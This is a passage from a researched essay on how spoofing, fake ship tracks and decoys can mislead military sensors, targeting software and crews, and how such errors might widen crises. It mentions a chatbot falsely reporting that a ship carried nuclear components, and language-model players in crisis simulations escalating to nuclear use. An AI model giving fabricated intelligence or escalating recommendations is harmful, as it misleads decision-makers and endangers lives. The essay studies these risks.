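A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position by comparing the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. The signals are faint after travelling about 20,000 kilometres, and the format of the ordinary civilian ones is public. A nearby transmitter can therefore *spoof* the receiver, sending stronger imitations with slightly different timing so that it calculates a false position. *Jamming*, which drowns out the signals, usually makes the receiver report a fault, but successful spoofing does not.

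Humphreys's laboratory in Texas demonstrated this in 2013 by drawing a 65-metre yacht off course in the Mediterranean, with its owner's consent. The bridge display showed the yacht holding its planned course while it was turning away.

Attack drones and missiles rely on the same satellites. Many Russian drones now carry 16-element antennas, which can suppress signals from unwanted directions. Anokhin cites these antennas as one reason more of the drones have hit their targets. Spoofing can divert a drone from a power station, but its warhead may still come down on a house or across a border.

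Ships use the *Automatic Identification System* (AIS) to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio so they can avoid collisions. Standard AIS messages include no proof of who sent them. If someone spoofs a ship's satellite navigation receiver, the crew will unknowingly broadcast a false position. In June 2017, at least 20 ships in the Black Sea appeared to be at an airport. Someone can also fabricate messages under a real ship's identity number, or insert false messages into a tracking company's data without transmitting anything.

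On the night of 18 June 2021, fabricated AIS tracks showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate HNLMS Evertsen leaving Odesa and sailing to within about two nautical miles of Russia's naval base at Sevastopol. The naval analyst H I Sutton reported for USNI News that live webcams showed both ships still moored in Odesa. Days later Defender did sail close to Crimea, and Russia said it had fired warning shots.

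Bjorn Bergman, an analyst working with the environmental groups SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch, found that the case was part of a pattern. Bergman examined known false tracks of Swedish naval ships for small features that their messages shared and genuine ones lacked, then searched a large archive for the same features. Bergman found false tracks of about a hundred warships from more than a dozen countries, dating from the summer of 2020 onward. For some, satellite images showed empty sea where the tracks placed the ships. Bergman could not establish who made the tracks.

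These tracks probably did not fool the Russian navy, because Russia's coastal radars would have shown that nothing was approaching Sevastopol. A false track is more likely to work in waters that nobody is monitoring by other means, or against a government, newspaper or computer program that has only the commercial data.

### Why a more robust model does not help

Training a recognition model to resist adversarial examples is meant to help it label images correctly despite misleading changes. A false radar echo or ship report is a different problem because the software may interpret it correctly. For example, a program designed to raise an alarm when a foreign warship enters territorial waters would be working as designed if Defender's false track triggered it.

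Suppose a decoy and an armed drone produce exactly the same radar measurement, m, and 60 per cent of incoming drones are armed. All that any model can truthfully report is

P(armed | m) = 0.6

for every one of them. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, it flags them all. At 0.7 it flags none, including the armed ones. More training cannot improve this, because the measurement contains nothing that separates the two. An officer looking at the same display has the same 60 per cent to go on.

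Only further evidence can help, such as data from another wavelength, a camera, a microphone or a webcam in Odesa. Sensor fusion provides this evidence only if its sources are independent. For example, a ship's AIS report and its own navigation log may both repeat the error of one spoofed receiver, even though they appear to be separate sources.

Automation matters most where software treats a reported identity or position as fact. A person may wonder why a destroyer would sail alone at night towards an enemy base, but software will flag the oddity only if someone has built in that check. False reports can also corrupt the training data of later models, because developers use AIS reports to label ships in satellite images.

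### Making the defender switch on its radars

A decoy can be useful even if nobody shoots at it. Air-defence crews often keep their radars off because an opponent can locate a radar by its transmissions. When a convincing threat appears, they must either switch them on or risk missing an attack. *Probing* means forcing that choice to see where the radars are and how the crews respond.

In 1982, Israel sent decoy drones towards Syrian missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. The crews turned on their radars and fired, and Israeli forces then attacked the batteries. Russia's decoys serve a similar purpose. According to the Associated Press, some carry a camera that sends live video and helps locate air defences just before the drone is lost. In Ukrinform's *Enemy now using more decoy drones than Shaheds*, the Ukrainian expert Kovalenko says the sheer number of decoys helps Russia find radars,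 missile systems and the mobile teams that shoot at drones.

For a country already at war, this is ordinary reconnaissance. In a standoff, the defender sees what may be the first wave of an attack, and each radar that responds reveals information an attacker would want before striking. Mobile batteries soon move, so the information is most valuable in the next few hours. The defender knows this, and cannot tell from the radar picture whether the other side was only gathering information.

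## How does a false picture lead to a wrong shot or a missed threat?

A few dozen decoys can fill a defender's screen with false alarms and make the defender miss more real targets. The alarm threshold connects these seemingly opposite effects.

### One set of decoys, two kinds of error

In an example with invented figures, a drone searches an area containing 1,000 objects, 10 of them missile launchers. Its recognition model detects 90 per cent of the launchers and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the other 990 objects. On average, the model reports 9 launchers and about 10 other objects, so about 48 per cent of its alarms are real.

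The enemy then sets out 40 decoys, each with a 70 per cent chance of triggering an alarm. The model still reports 9 launchers, but they now sit among 47 alarms. In general,

share of alarms that are real = L·d / (L·d + D·a + C·f)

where L is the number of launchers and d the share of them that the model detects, D is the number of decoys and a the share that trigger an alarm, and C is the number of other objects and f the false-alarm rate for them.

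The defender can respond by raising the alarm threshold. Suppose this cuts the detection rate to 60 per cent for launchers, 30 per cent for decoys and 0.1 per cent for everything else.

| Situation | Launchers reported | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Launchers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 9 | 10 | 48% | 1 |
| 40 decoys, same threshold | 9 | 38 | 19% | 1 |
| 40 decoys, higher threshold | 6 | 13 | 32% | 4 |

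With the higher threshold, the operator sees 19 alarms, as many as before the decoys arrived. But two thirds of them are now false instead of half, and the model misses four launchers instead of one.

Keeping the threshold low is better only if the crew has time to check all 47 alarms. If it can check only 20 and picks them at random, it will look at fewer than four launchers on average, whereas with the higher threshold it could check all six launchers that the model reports. Checking the highest scores first in effect raises the threshold, but this works only while launchers tend to score higher than decoys. That may not be true if developers trained the model on dummies that analysts had mistaken for real launchers.

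### When a doubtful target is worth a shot

Whether to fire also depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the target is real, M the harm done by letting a real one go, and F the harm done by firing at something else. Firing does less expected harm than holding fire when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

If letting a launcher go is four times as bad as hitting the wrong object, the crew should fire whenever p is above 20 per cent. It would fire at the alarms in the first row of the table, where p is 48 per cent, but not at those in the second, where p is 19 per cent. In the second case, the decoys would have protected the launchers without hiding any of them. If some of the objects might be buses full of people, F is far larger and the crew needs much stronger evidence before firing.

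This rule leaves out a third choice: to wait and look again. A crew with ten minutes can call the aircraft by radio, ask a neighbouring unit or watch where the track goes. Time pressure removes that choice, so the crew must either fire on weak evidence or accept the risk of holding fire. Saturation has a similar effect, because a crew with 47 alarms to check in ten minutes has less than 13 seconds for each.

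Prior expectation affects p itself. The standard rule for updating a belief is

odds after = odds before × (h / n)

where h is the chance of seeing this evidence if the object is hostile and n is the chance of seeing it if the object is harmless. Suppose that a radar track is three times as likely to come from an attacking aircraft as from an airliner. On a quiet day, when one track in 1,000 is hostile, the probability of an attack rises to only 0.3 per cent. If a warning has led the crew to think that an attacker and an airliner are equally likely, the same track raises it to 75 per cent.

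It is reasonable for a crew to expect an attack if the warning it received is sound. But if the crew also reads an unclear height or code as hostile because of that expectation, it counts the warning twice, once as a reason to expect an attacker and again as part of the evidence.

### What a human check adds

Having a person approve every shot may or may not improve the result. Suppose a reviewer goes through the 47 alarms, recognises three quarters of the false ones and wrongly rejects one launcher in ten. The share of real targets on the approved list rises from 19 to 46 per cent, which almost cancels the effect of the decoys. If the reviewer is rushed and recognises only a quarter of the false alarms, the share rises to just 22 per cent, although officials would describe both systems as leaving the final decision to a human.

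Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, said in an interview for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small". But more time would not help a reviewer who sees only the same blurred image the model was given, or only a summary of the record that produced the error.

### Experiments on following the machine

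Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people take a machine's advice on a military task. They asked roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's, judging by features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

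In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described the source as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice.

How often they did so after advice from an AI depended on their *AI background*, an index of their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. The estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background, rose to a peak of 25 per cent as background increased, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and more knowledge corrects this. However, few participants were at the top of the scale, since only 25 answered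 both knowledge questions correctly.

It is also doubtful how much of this was bias. The rate includes people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one. Participants correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, when guessing would have given 2.5, and someone who is close to guessing has good reason to take advice. Those who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers after advice from an AI 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

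In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report a newer experiment that separates good advice from bad. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could see the right answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8 per cent of the time and the civilians 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores. The cadets also paid more attention to quality, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been through extensive testing.

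Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the difference but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were much better at the task to begin with: they identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. The surveys were also three years apart.

The paper probably overstates how often people distrusted good advice. It reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make distrust of good advice far more common than trust in bad advice. But only about half of the advice was correct, so people would have had to reject nearly nine tenths of the correct advice. That is unlikely, since they had recognised most of the practice aircraft. The count probably includes many rounds in which people had no need to switch because their first answer already matched the advice.

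Participants in both experiments always had an aircraft in front of them, so neither experiment could measure how often people miss a threat because the machine raises no alarm. No participant faced an enemy trying to make the machine fail. A deceiver may do best against a system that is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made errors by following automation more often when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

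### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter. American commanders in the Gulf had reason to fear waiting too long. The year before, an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the Stark had not fired in its own defence.

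The machine contributed least to the error. The Navy's inquiry found that Aegis, the system that combines the ship's radar data and controls its weapons, had worked as designed. The system's recordings show the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code. These data pointed to an airliner, but identifying the aircraft was the crew's job, so Kahn and colleagues go too far when they write that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this. The display made it hard for the crew to see whether the aircraft was climbing, because the large screens did not show altitude and somebody had to compare successive numbers on a smaller one.

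The crew's errors were more serious. One operator reported a military code, probably picked up from another aircraft on the runway at Bandar Abbas. Others told the captain that the airliner was descending towards the ship when it was climbing. The inquiry called this "scenario fulfillment", meaning the crew fitted what they saw to the attack they expected. The commander of a nearby American frigate, the USS Sides, was watching the same aircraft and judged it was no threat.

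The crew's procedures left few chances to correct the mistake. The captain had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The ship could not listen to civilian air traffic control, and its radio warnings did not address the airliner in a way its pilots would clearly have recognised.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen in all. Both errors began with the Patriot's software, which classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on a radar) and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

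According to the British inquiry, broad classification rules contributed to the Tornado's loss, and the aircraft's friend-or-foe transponder was probably not working. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they thought was self-defence. They also lacked the communications equipment that would have connected them to their headquarters, where others might have recognised the aircraft. In the F/A-18 case, the missile crew appear to have readied their launchers while the system was in automatic mode, and the system fired.

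The crews accepted wrong labels, but the army had trained them to trust the system and had set it up to act quickly. Horowitz and Kahn describe a mix of human and machine failures, made easier by the practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

The Patriot crews also had to pick out a few enemy missiles among thousands of friendly flights. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, pointed out in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in an area with up to 60 Patriot units. That gave the batteries millions of opportunities to misclassify a friendly aircraft, while they engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Even a very low error rate could therefore produce a few fatal mistakes.

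### Ukraine International Airlines 752

On 8 January 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 a few minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defence crews were expecting a counter-attack.

Iran's investigators traced the error to a crew that had moved its mobile launcher and failed to realign it. The launcher's bearings were off by more than 100 degrees, so an airliner flying away from Tehran appeared to be approaching. The operator took the aircraft for a cruise missile, tried to reach the command centre, got no reply and fired without the required permission. The track stayed on the screen after the first missile, and the operator fired a second.

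The most consequential procedural failure occurred above the operator's level, when Iran left its airspace open to civilian flights on a night it was expecting missiles. Several other airliners had taken off safely that morning. In 2021, a Canadian government team found no evidence that the attack was premeditated, but it blamed senior Iranian officials for recklessness and complained that Iran had not backed its account with evidence. Outsiders have therefore been unable to confirm Iran's explanation that the radar was misaligned.

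In all three cases the crew already expected an attack and had little time to test that belief. A deceiver might be able to cause such a mistake without fooling the machine. The recorded data aboard the Vincennes were correct, and a false warning that fighters were coming might have had as much effect as a false radar track.

### The school in Minab

People disagree more about the role of AI in the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. American missiles hit the school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US air campaign. The monitoring group Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, most of them children.

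Just Security explains that the school building had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base, and that American intelligence still listed it as a military target. By 2018, satellite images showed brightly painted walls, playground markings and a football pitch. An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that was not linked to the main targeting database. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports these details from a Bloomberg investigation.

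In March 2026, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans for the strike (Albergotti 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). They said a fixed site like this would have come from a list the US had compiled over decades, whereas the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Human reviewers would normally have rechecked the target in the day or two before the strike, but with only outdated information, they would have had little reason to doubt it. Software that compares old and new satellite images might have revealed the new walls, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison.

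By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review were attributing a larger role to AI. They told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too heavily on Palantir's Maven software. The school was entered into Maven with other candidates and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected the software to flag old or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

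These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People created the false label, and nothing published so far indicates that a recognition model misread a picture of the school, so a higher alarm threshold would have made no difference. People still dispute how much Maven reduced the chance of anyone noticing the error, by cutting work on target lists from hours to minutes and by giving users the impression that it had checked the records. Palantir has since added a function that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and it has reportedly caught some. It is therefore plausible, but not certain, that an automatic check could have helped at Minab.

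The procedures for checking targets also failed. Officials had repeatedly warned that intelligence on Iranian targets needed rechecking, according to CNN sources cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The US Middle East command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site before the launch. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the US had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, O'Connor reports. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up such errors if it merely copies existing tasks.

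Software can also produce the false assumption. Torpey describes how a chatbot used by an American special-operations analyst wrongly reported that a Chinese-flagged ship in the Middle East was carrying nuclear weapon components, supposedly to Iran. Nobody had planted the story, but US forces nearly boarded the ship because of it.

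## Why might a false engagement or a missed threat widen a crisis?

In a crisis, each government tries to judge whether the other is about to attack, and a mistaken shot or an overlooked missile becomes part of the evidence. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two perfectly rational players could end up at war because each feared the other was about to strike.

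### The fear of striking second

Schelling gave the example of a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder may shoot for fear of being shot, the burglar knows this, and the householder knows that the burglar knows.

An example with invented figures shows how a warning system enters into this. Suppose a government puts the cost of waiting and being hit at 100. It puts the cost of striking first at 60, because a first strike destroys some enemy weapons but still starts a war. Waiting costs nothing if no attack comes. If p is the probability that the other side is about to attack, striking first is cheaper when

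100 × p > 60, or p > 0.6

Before any warning, the government puts p at 5 per cent. Its warning system detects 90 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 2 per cent of cases where there is no attack. After an alarm,

p = (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.70

so striking pays. Deception changes what the same alarm is worth:

| Warning system | Chance of attack after an alarm | Chance of attack with no alarm |
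|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 70% | 0.5% |
| Decoys raise false alarms to 20% | 19% | 0.7% |
| Concealment cuts detection to 50% | 57% | 2.6% |

In 1,000 crises like this one, 950 would involve no attack. The system would give a false alarm in 19 of those 950 without decoys, and in 190 with them. A leader unaware of the decoys would still take each alarm to mean a 70 per cent chance of attack, and would strike in response to all 190 false alarms. If the leader knew about the decoys, they would hold fire, but they would also ignore the 45 real alarms.

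Concealment makes even the alarms that do sound weaker evidence of an attack. If the system catches only half of all attacks, an alarm means a 57 per cent chance that an attack is under way, just below the level at which striking is worthwhile. The absence of an alarm is also less reassuring, because the remaining risk of attack is five times as high as it would be without concealment. Schelling pointed out in *The strategy of conflict* (1980, first published 1960) that warning systems also trade off false positives against false negatives.

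The fear becomes reciprocal once a leader thinks about the other side's warning system. Suppose decoys have corrupted both systems equally, and a leader who knows this believes that the rival does not. The rival will then strike on a false alarm one time in five, even without wanting war. The chance of being attacked is therefore

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24

If the leader's estimate starts at 24 per cent, the alarm that earlier raised it to 19 per cent now raises it to 59 per cent, almost enough to justify striking first. Had the leader originally started at 7 per cent instead of 5, the estimate would now be high enough to justify a first strike.

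The result depends heavily on how much a side gains by striking first. Suppose both sides have a *second-strike force*, meaning nuclear weapons able to survive an attack and retaliate. Striking first might then mean a loss of 95 instead of 60, and even a 70 per cent alarm would not justify it. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling accordingly ranked a force that can survive as the United States' first need, to protect against dangers including false alarms and deliberate mischief. Decoys may help such a force survive.

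The case for this route to war is theoretical. The arithmetic shows that attacking out of fear can be rational, but real leaders may not reason this way, and no government publishes the probability at which it would attack.

### Retaliation for a wrong shot

A simpler route begins when a deceived crew fires at the wrong target and kills someone, leaving the victims' government to decide how to respond. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) distinguishes practical motives for retaliating, such as destroying the missile battery before it fires again or protecting a reputation for resolve, from emotional ones, chiefly anger and a wish for revenge.

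An apology may not remove either motive. Even a government that fired on purpose could claim that the enemy had deceived its software, so the claim proves little without data that armed forces are reluctant to release. The state that set out the decoys may share the blame for the deaths, but admitting this would reveal the decoys.

Historical evidence for the link between deaths and retaliation is stronger than the evidence for the role of deception. Lin-Greenberg notes that when Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 1969 the United States mobilised forces on a large scale after North Korea shot down a reconnaissance plane and killed 31 Americans. Neither Russia nor the United States went to war with the country that had shot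 down its aircraft.

### Attacks that seem to threaten nuclear forces

An army may jam or spoof a radar for a limited purpose, such as protecting a reconnaissance flight, but an army about to attack would probably do the same. Suppose that a radar is blinded at the start of 90 per cent of attacks and in 10 per cent of crises that involve no attack. If the defender put the chance of attack at 5 per cent beforehand, losing the radar raises it to 32 per cent. The defender also has one fewer sensor for checking whether an attack is under way.

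The danger is greater if the sensor also serves nuclear forces. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment calls this mixing of nuclear and conventional systems *entanglement*. An early-warning satellite, for example, may be used to detect both conventional missiles on a battlefield and nuclear missiles aimed at a homeland. An enemy who blinds it to win the conventional battle may appear to be preparing a nuclear strike.

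Ordinary bombing can create the same impression. In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992), Posen argued that conventional operations could create pressure to use nuclear weapons even if nobody had made a mistake or wanted a nuclear war. In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), he had already made this argument about NATO's northern flank, where a campaign against Soviet submarines might also have threatened those carrying nuclear missiles.

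Deception can also lead an attacker to strike nuclear forces by mistake. Some launchers can carry either nuclear or conventional missiles, and some nuclear launchers look like conventional ones from the air. If camouflage causes a recognition model to label a nuclear launcher as conventional, the attacker may destroy part of a second-strike force without knowing it. The defender would see its nuclear weapons being destroyed and might conclude that it had to use the rest or lose them.

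Non-nuclear technologies can contribute to growing danger even if an opponent only believes they can threaten its nuclear forces, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Emerging Risks and Declining Norms in the Age of Technological Innovation*. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that experts convened by RAND feared AI-assisted intelligence would persuade governments that their nuclear weapons were no longer safe. The experts also worried that commanders might order strikes on the advice of software that someone had fed false information.

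Nobody has fought a nuclear war, so these arguments rest on theory and on what is known of military plans. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* acknowledges that there is too little evidence to measure AI's effect on nuclear danger. It predicts that governments that trust their second-strike forces will take fewer risks with automation. If so, the governments most worried about losing their weapons would be the most likely to rely on fast warning software that an opponent could deceive.

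### Exchanges at machine speed

Trading programs have occasionally driven share prices down within minutes by reacting to one another, and stock markets now have rules to limit these "flash crashes". Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, has warned of a military equivalent, a "flash war", in which autonomous weapons respond to each other faster than people can intervene. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists this among the common worries about military AI.

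A decoy could start an exchange of fire between two automated systems. The decoy approaches a ship, the ship's defensive software fires a missile, and the other side's software classifies the launch as an attack and returns fire. If each response takes five seconds and a government needs ten minutes to convene, the two systems could respond 120 times before anyone in authority has discussed the first. No one has the authority to suspend two opposing armed forces at once, the way financial regulators can suspend trading.

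David Danks, then a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, worries more about the information that reaches decision-makers than about the weapons. In IEEE Spectrum, he accepts that a person working closely with a machine would usually catch an adversarial example, but warns that much intelligence data never reaches a person. Some systems process images on the sensor and pass on only what looks unusual, so the original image that would have exposed the trick may no longer exist. Leaders could then make a slow and careful decision based on false information.

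The idea of a flash war assumes that governments will let software decide when to widen a fight. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that leaders generally want to keep control over escalation and that modern armed forces test their systems strictly. But it also describes how fear of losing a fast conventional war could push governments towards launching on warning or giving commanders advance authority to fire. So far, the only evidence for machine-speed escalation is the comparison with financial markets and a wargame.

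### A third party that provokes both sides

The political scientist James Johnson has warned that AI could make it easier for a third party to set off a "catalytic" war by misleading two nuclear-armed states into fighting each other. The source of such a deception can be hard to trace. Bergman, for example, could not identify who made the false warship tracks of 2020 and 2021.

Baliga and Sjöström, in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, work out when a provocation of this kind should succeed. In their model, two leaders each choose a hawkish action, such as sending troops to a disputed area, or a dovish one. A leader's gain from being hawkish is

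μ − c + (d − μ) × p

Here p is the probability that the other leader will be hawkish, c is the loss from taking the hawkish action, d is the harm from being caught out by an aggressive opponent, and μ is the benefit of being aggressive towards a peaceful one. If c is 60, d is 100 and μ is close to zero, the hawkish action is the better choice when p is above about 60 per cent, as in the first-strike example.

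When d exceeds μ, fear makes each leader more aggressive, and a hawkish third party can exploit this with just a public message. One leader becomes more hawkish on hearing it, and the other, expecting this, does too. The message works even though both leaders know the sender wants conflict, because neither can count on the other to ignore it. When μ exceeds d, a leader who expects aggression does better to back down, so the provocation fails.

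Applied to deception, the model implies that exposing a forged radar track might not calm a crisis if each government still expects the other to react to it. But in the model, the provocateur knows how hawkish one of the leaders is, as that country's own intelligence service might. An outsider who forges ship tracks often won't know this. Baliga and Sjöström find that provocation can then backfire, with the leader whom the provocateur hoped to stir up staying peaceful while the other turns hawkish.

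This route is also mainly theoretical. The paper's examples include attacks in India in 2001 and 2008 by militants whom Baliga and Sjöström describe as sponsored by Pakistani intelligence. Those attacks raised tension between two nuclear powers, but they involved real violence, which is harder to dismiss than a suspicious track on a screen.

### Evidence that used to be hard to fake

The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished between two kinds of evidence that governments use to judge each other, *signals* and *indices*. A signal gets its meaning from convention, as a diplomatic warning does, and a liar can send one as easily as an honest government. An index is evidence that observers trust because they believe it is tied to a state's capabilities or intentions. Schelling likewise thought a state's manoeuvres have "an evidential quality that mere speech has not", though they may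 be deliberately deceptive.

Targeting and warning software relies largely on indices, which are physical evidence such as an engine's heat, an aircraft's radar echo or a column of launchers leaving its base. Deception makes these indices more like signals, which are sent deliberately. Russia can give a foam drone the radar echo of an armed one for $2,000 to $3,000, so an observer has to ask who wanted the echo to be seen, as with a diplomatic note.

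Decoys and other faked evidence can also make a crisis harder to end. A government that wants to calm things down may pull its launchers back from a border in view of satellites. If the other side knows that dummies are common, it may suspect that the vehicles on the road are inflatable and the real launchers are still in place. The withdrawal has then reduced the first government's readiness without reassuring the other side.

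Jervis knew that states could manipulate indices, and what has changed is mostly that manipulation is cheaper and more common. A government with several independent sensors should still have some evidence it can trust, but a poorer state that depends on commercial satellite images and public ship tracks would have less.

### Why historians doubt accidental war

The main objection to all these routes is that wars rarely seem to start this way. Richard Betts's *Striking First* (2003) cites Dan Reiter's count of only three pre-emptive wars in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and Israel's attack on its neighbours in 1967. Betts explains that governments hold back because they can rarely tell whether an opponent's preparations are aggressive or precautionary. If so, deception could make leaders more hesitant when they know about it, but would be more dangerous if it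 left them falsely certain.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg has argued that the record of 1914 does not support treating the First World War as a war that nobody chose, though it was long the standard example of one. He says the leaders understood what mobilising their armies meant and did not simply lose control. The historian David Stevenson told the Carnegie Council that leaders on both sides took steps they knew to be dangerous. In *The problem with accidental war*, Quackenbush (2023) objects that theories of deterrence and bargaining still use accidental war as a building block, although modern research on 1914 points to deliberate choices.

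Governments can also stop a crisis from escalating. CNAS's *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024) notes that American leaders did not retaliate when Soviet troops shot down a spy plane during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A contributor to an H-Diplo forum on Trachtenberg's account of 1914 observes that the risk of war is what pushes states to compromise, so the danger itself may help prevent escalation. Pottinger and Turpin (2024) consider the fear of accidental war harmful because it could make Taiwan and the United States so tentative that they look weak.

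These arguments are strong against the idea of a war that no leader decides to fight, but weaker against a war that a leader deliberately orders because of false evidence. Jervis counts a war as inadvertent if the states could have avoided it without sacrificing their core values, and a first strike prompted by decoys could easily meet that definition. Betts thinks the American attack that China feared in 1950 would almost certainly never have come. At least one of Reiter's three wars therefore began with a misjudged threat, though as far as anyone knows, not because of a decoy.

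### What players did in wargames

Because there are so few real cases, researchers have run wargames. Lin-Greenberg divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after the fictional state of Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring country. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, and three that it was a plane whose four crew members had died.

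All three crewed-aircraft teams recommended military strikes, and none of the four drone teams did. The drone teams proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, flights further from the border, fighter escorts and a show of force. The sample is tiny, but if the type of aircraft had made no difference, there was only a 1 in 35 chance that random assignment would put all three teams that favored strikes in the crewed group.

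Losing the crewed plane in this experiment also meant losing four lives, so the effect of the deaths can't be separated from that of the type of aircraft, though the deaths probably mattered more. This suggests that a missile fired at an unarmed decoy is unlikely to widen a crisis, but one that a decoy diverts onto a crewed aircraft might. The teams played against a script, so the games could not test whether Katunia would have hit back. Everyone also knew who had fired, which would be less clear after a successful deception.

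Drones may increase the number of incidents even if each one is less dangerous. In MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg says states are willing to use uncrewed aircraft during disputes because they are cheaper and put no crew at risk. If states sent ten times as many aircraft into contested areas and each loss was a tenth as likely to lead to fighting, the overall risk would stay the same. Lin-Greenberg also expects that repeated losses could eventually provoke a stronger response, especially from a state with few drones.

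RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), an interview with project leader Yuna Wong, describes a wargame set in a future where China dominates its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to counterbalance it, and everyone has autonomous weapons. The designers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anybody caring, but the machines escalated in ways the players had not expected and could not manage, until people died, which Wong said made it "a different game."

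The two results are consistent, because in both, players became much more willing to escalate once people had died. Losing only a drone did not have this effect on Lin-Greenberg's teams, while in RAND's game fast autonomous systems led to deaths and the players escalated. RAND's report adds that players showed resolve by changing how much autonomy their weapons had, and that machines will probably be worse than people at recognising attempts to de-escalate. But RAND describes the report as exploratory, and it draws on a single wargame, so another group of players might have stopped sooner.

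Some researchers now use language models as players in crisis simulations. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put two imaginary nuclear powers into a border crisis. The AI players avoided war when they set their own goals, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. An earlier study by Kenneth Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of simulations. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and cannot say how much of the difference comes from the goals, the rules or the models. Their result still suggests that when people ask software for advice in a crisis, the wording of the request may affect how aggressive the advice is.

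The largest of these experiments comes closest to testing Schelling's fear. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) had 580 players in 115 teams act as the cabinet of a nuclear state in a territorial dispute. Some teams learned that the enemy might be able to disrupt their nuclear command system, and others learned that they could disrupt the enemy's. The remaining teams were told both or neither.

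Knowing that their own system was vulnerable did not push teams to use nuclear weapons first, but it led some to hand launch authority to lower commanders or automated systems, which makes an accidental launch more likely. The greater danger came from teams that could disrupt the enemy's system, because confidence in this advantage encouraged them to attack the enemy's nuclear forces. These players were thinking about hacked command systems, not deceived recognition models, but a government that believed its decoys or false signals had blinded the other side could become overconfident in the same way, even if the deception had worked as poorly as RAND's patches did in the desert.

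## Can deception make a crisis safer?

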